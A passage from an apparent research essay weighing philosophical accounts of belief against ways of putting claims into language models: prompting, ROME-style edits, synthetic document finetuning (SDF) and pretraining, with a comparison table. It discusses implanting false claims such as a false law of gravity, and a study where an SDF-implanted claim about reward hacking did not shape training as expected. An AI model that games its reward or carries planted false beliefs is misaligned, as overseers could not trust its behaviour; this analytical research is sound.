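The accounts of belief differ on which ways of getting a claim into a model count as making the model believe it. The table applies each account to a claim in the prompt, a ROME-style edit, a claim implanted by SDF and a fact the model learned well in pretraining.

| Account | Claim in the prompt | Direct edit | SDF claim | Well-learned fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | Only until someone challenges it | No | Yes if plausible | Yes |
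| Dispositions | In between | In between, but close to no | Yes if plausible, otherwise in between | Yes, with gaps |
| Access and integration | Yes, while it is in the prompt | No, because it is isolated | Mostly yes | Yes |
| Four standards | Good on use, uncertain on coherence | Fails on coherence | Good if plausible, otherwise poor on coherence | Comes closest |
| Models have no beliefs | No | No | No | No |

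The accounts disagree most about the prompted claim. The model can report it and reason from it, which is nearly everything Stich requires of a belief. But prompted models often drop the claim when challenged, and an observer would predict this better by assuming the model is going along with an instruction than by assuming it believes the claim. On a dispositional account, persistence is one of the dispositions associated with belief that the model lacks, and how much this matters depends on why you are asking.

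The direct edit is a weak case of belief on every account. Dennett starts by assuming that a believer accepts all the consequences of its beliefs, and lowers this standard when behaviour requires it. For an edited fact, the observer would have to lower it so far that attributing the belief would help predict little beyond the model's answers to the edited question and its rewordings. The edit also seems to suppress the old fact without erasing it, which makes the model's behaviour even harder to predict.

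Even when a language model has learned a fact well, its knowledge has gaps that would be strange in a person, such as being unable to reverse the fact. People sometimes have trouble recalling a name too, but they rarely need to read a fact in both orders before they can use it in both.

Whether a model counts as believing a claim taught through synthetic document finetuning (SDF) depends mostly on the claim. A model taught a false law of gravity calculates with that law but rejects it in a direct comparison. Under the intentional stance, we therefore can't attribute a stable belief to the model, and the claim fails on coherence. A dispositional account can simply record both behaviors.

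None of the accounts settles how much importance to give to *Shallow Beliefs*. Herrmann and Levinstein deliberately set no standard for the coherence of a model's beliefs while training changes its weights, partly because researchers have few ways to measure it. Proponents of the dispositional account could add an effect on later learning to its cluster of dispositions. By that test, the claim about reward hacking was a belief in conversation but did not have the effect in training that Jose and Stastny expected a belief to have.
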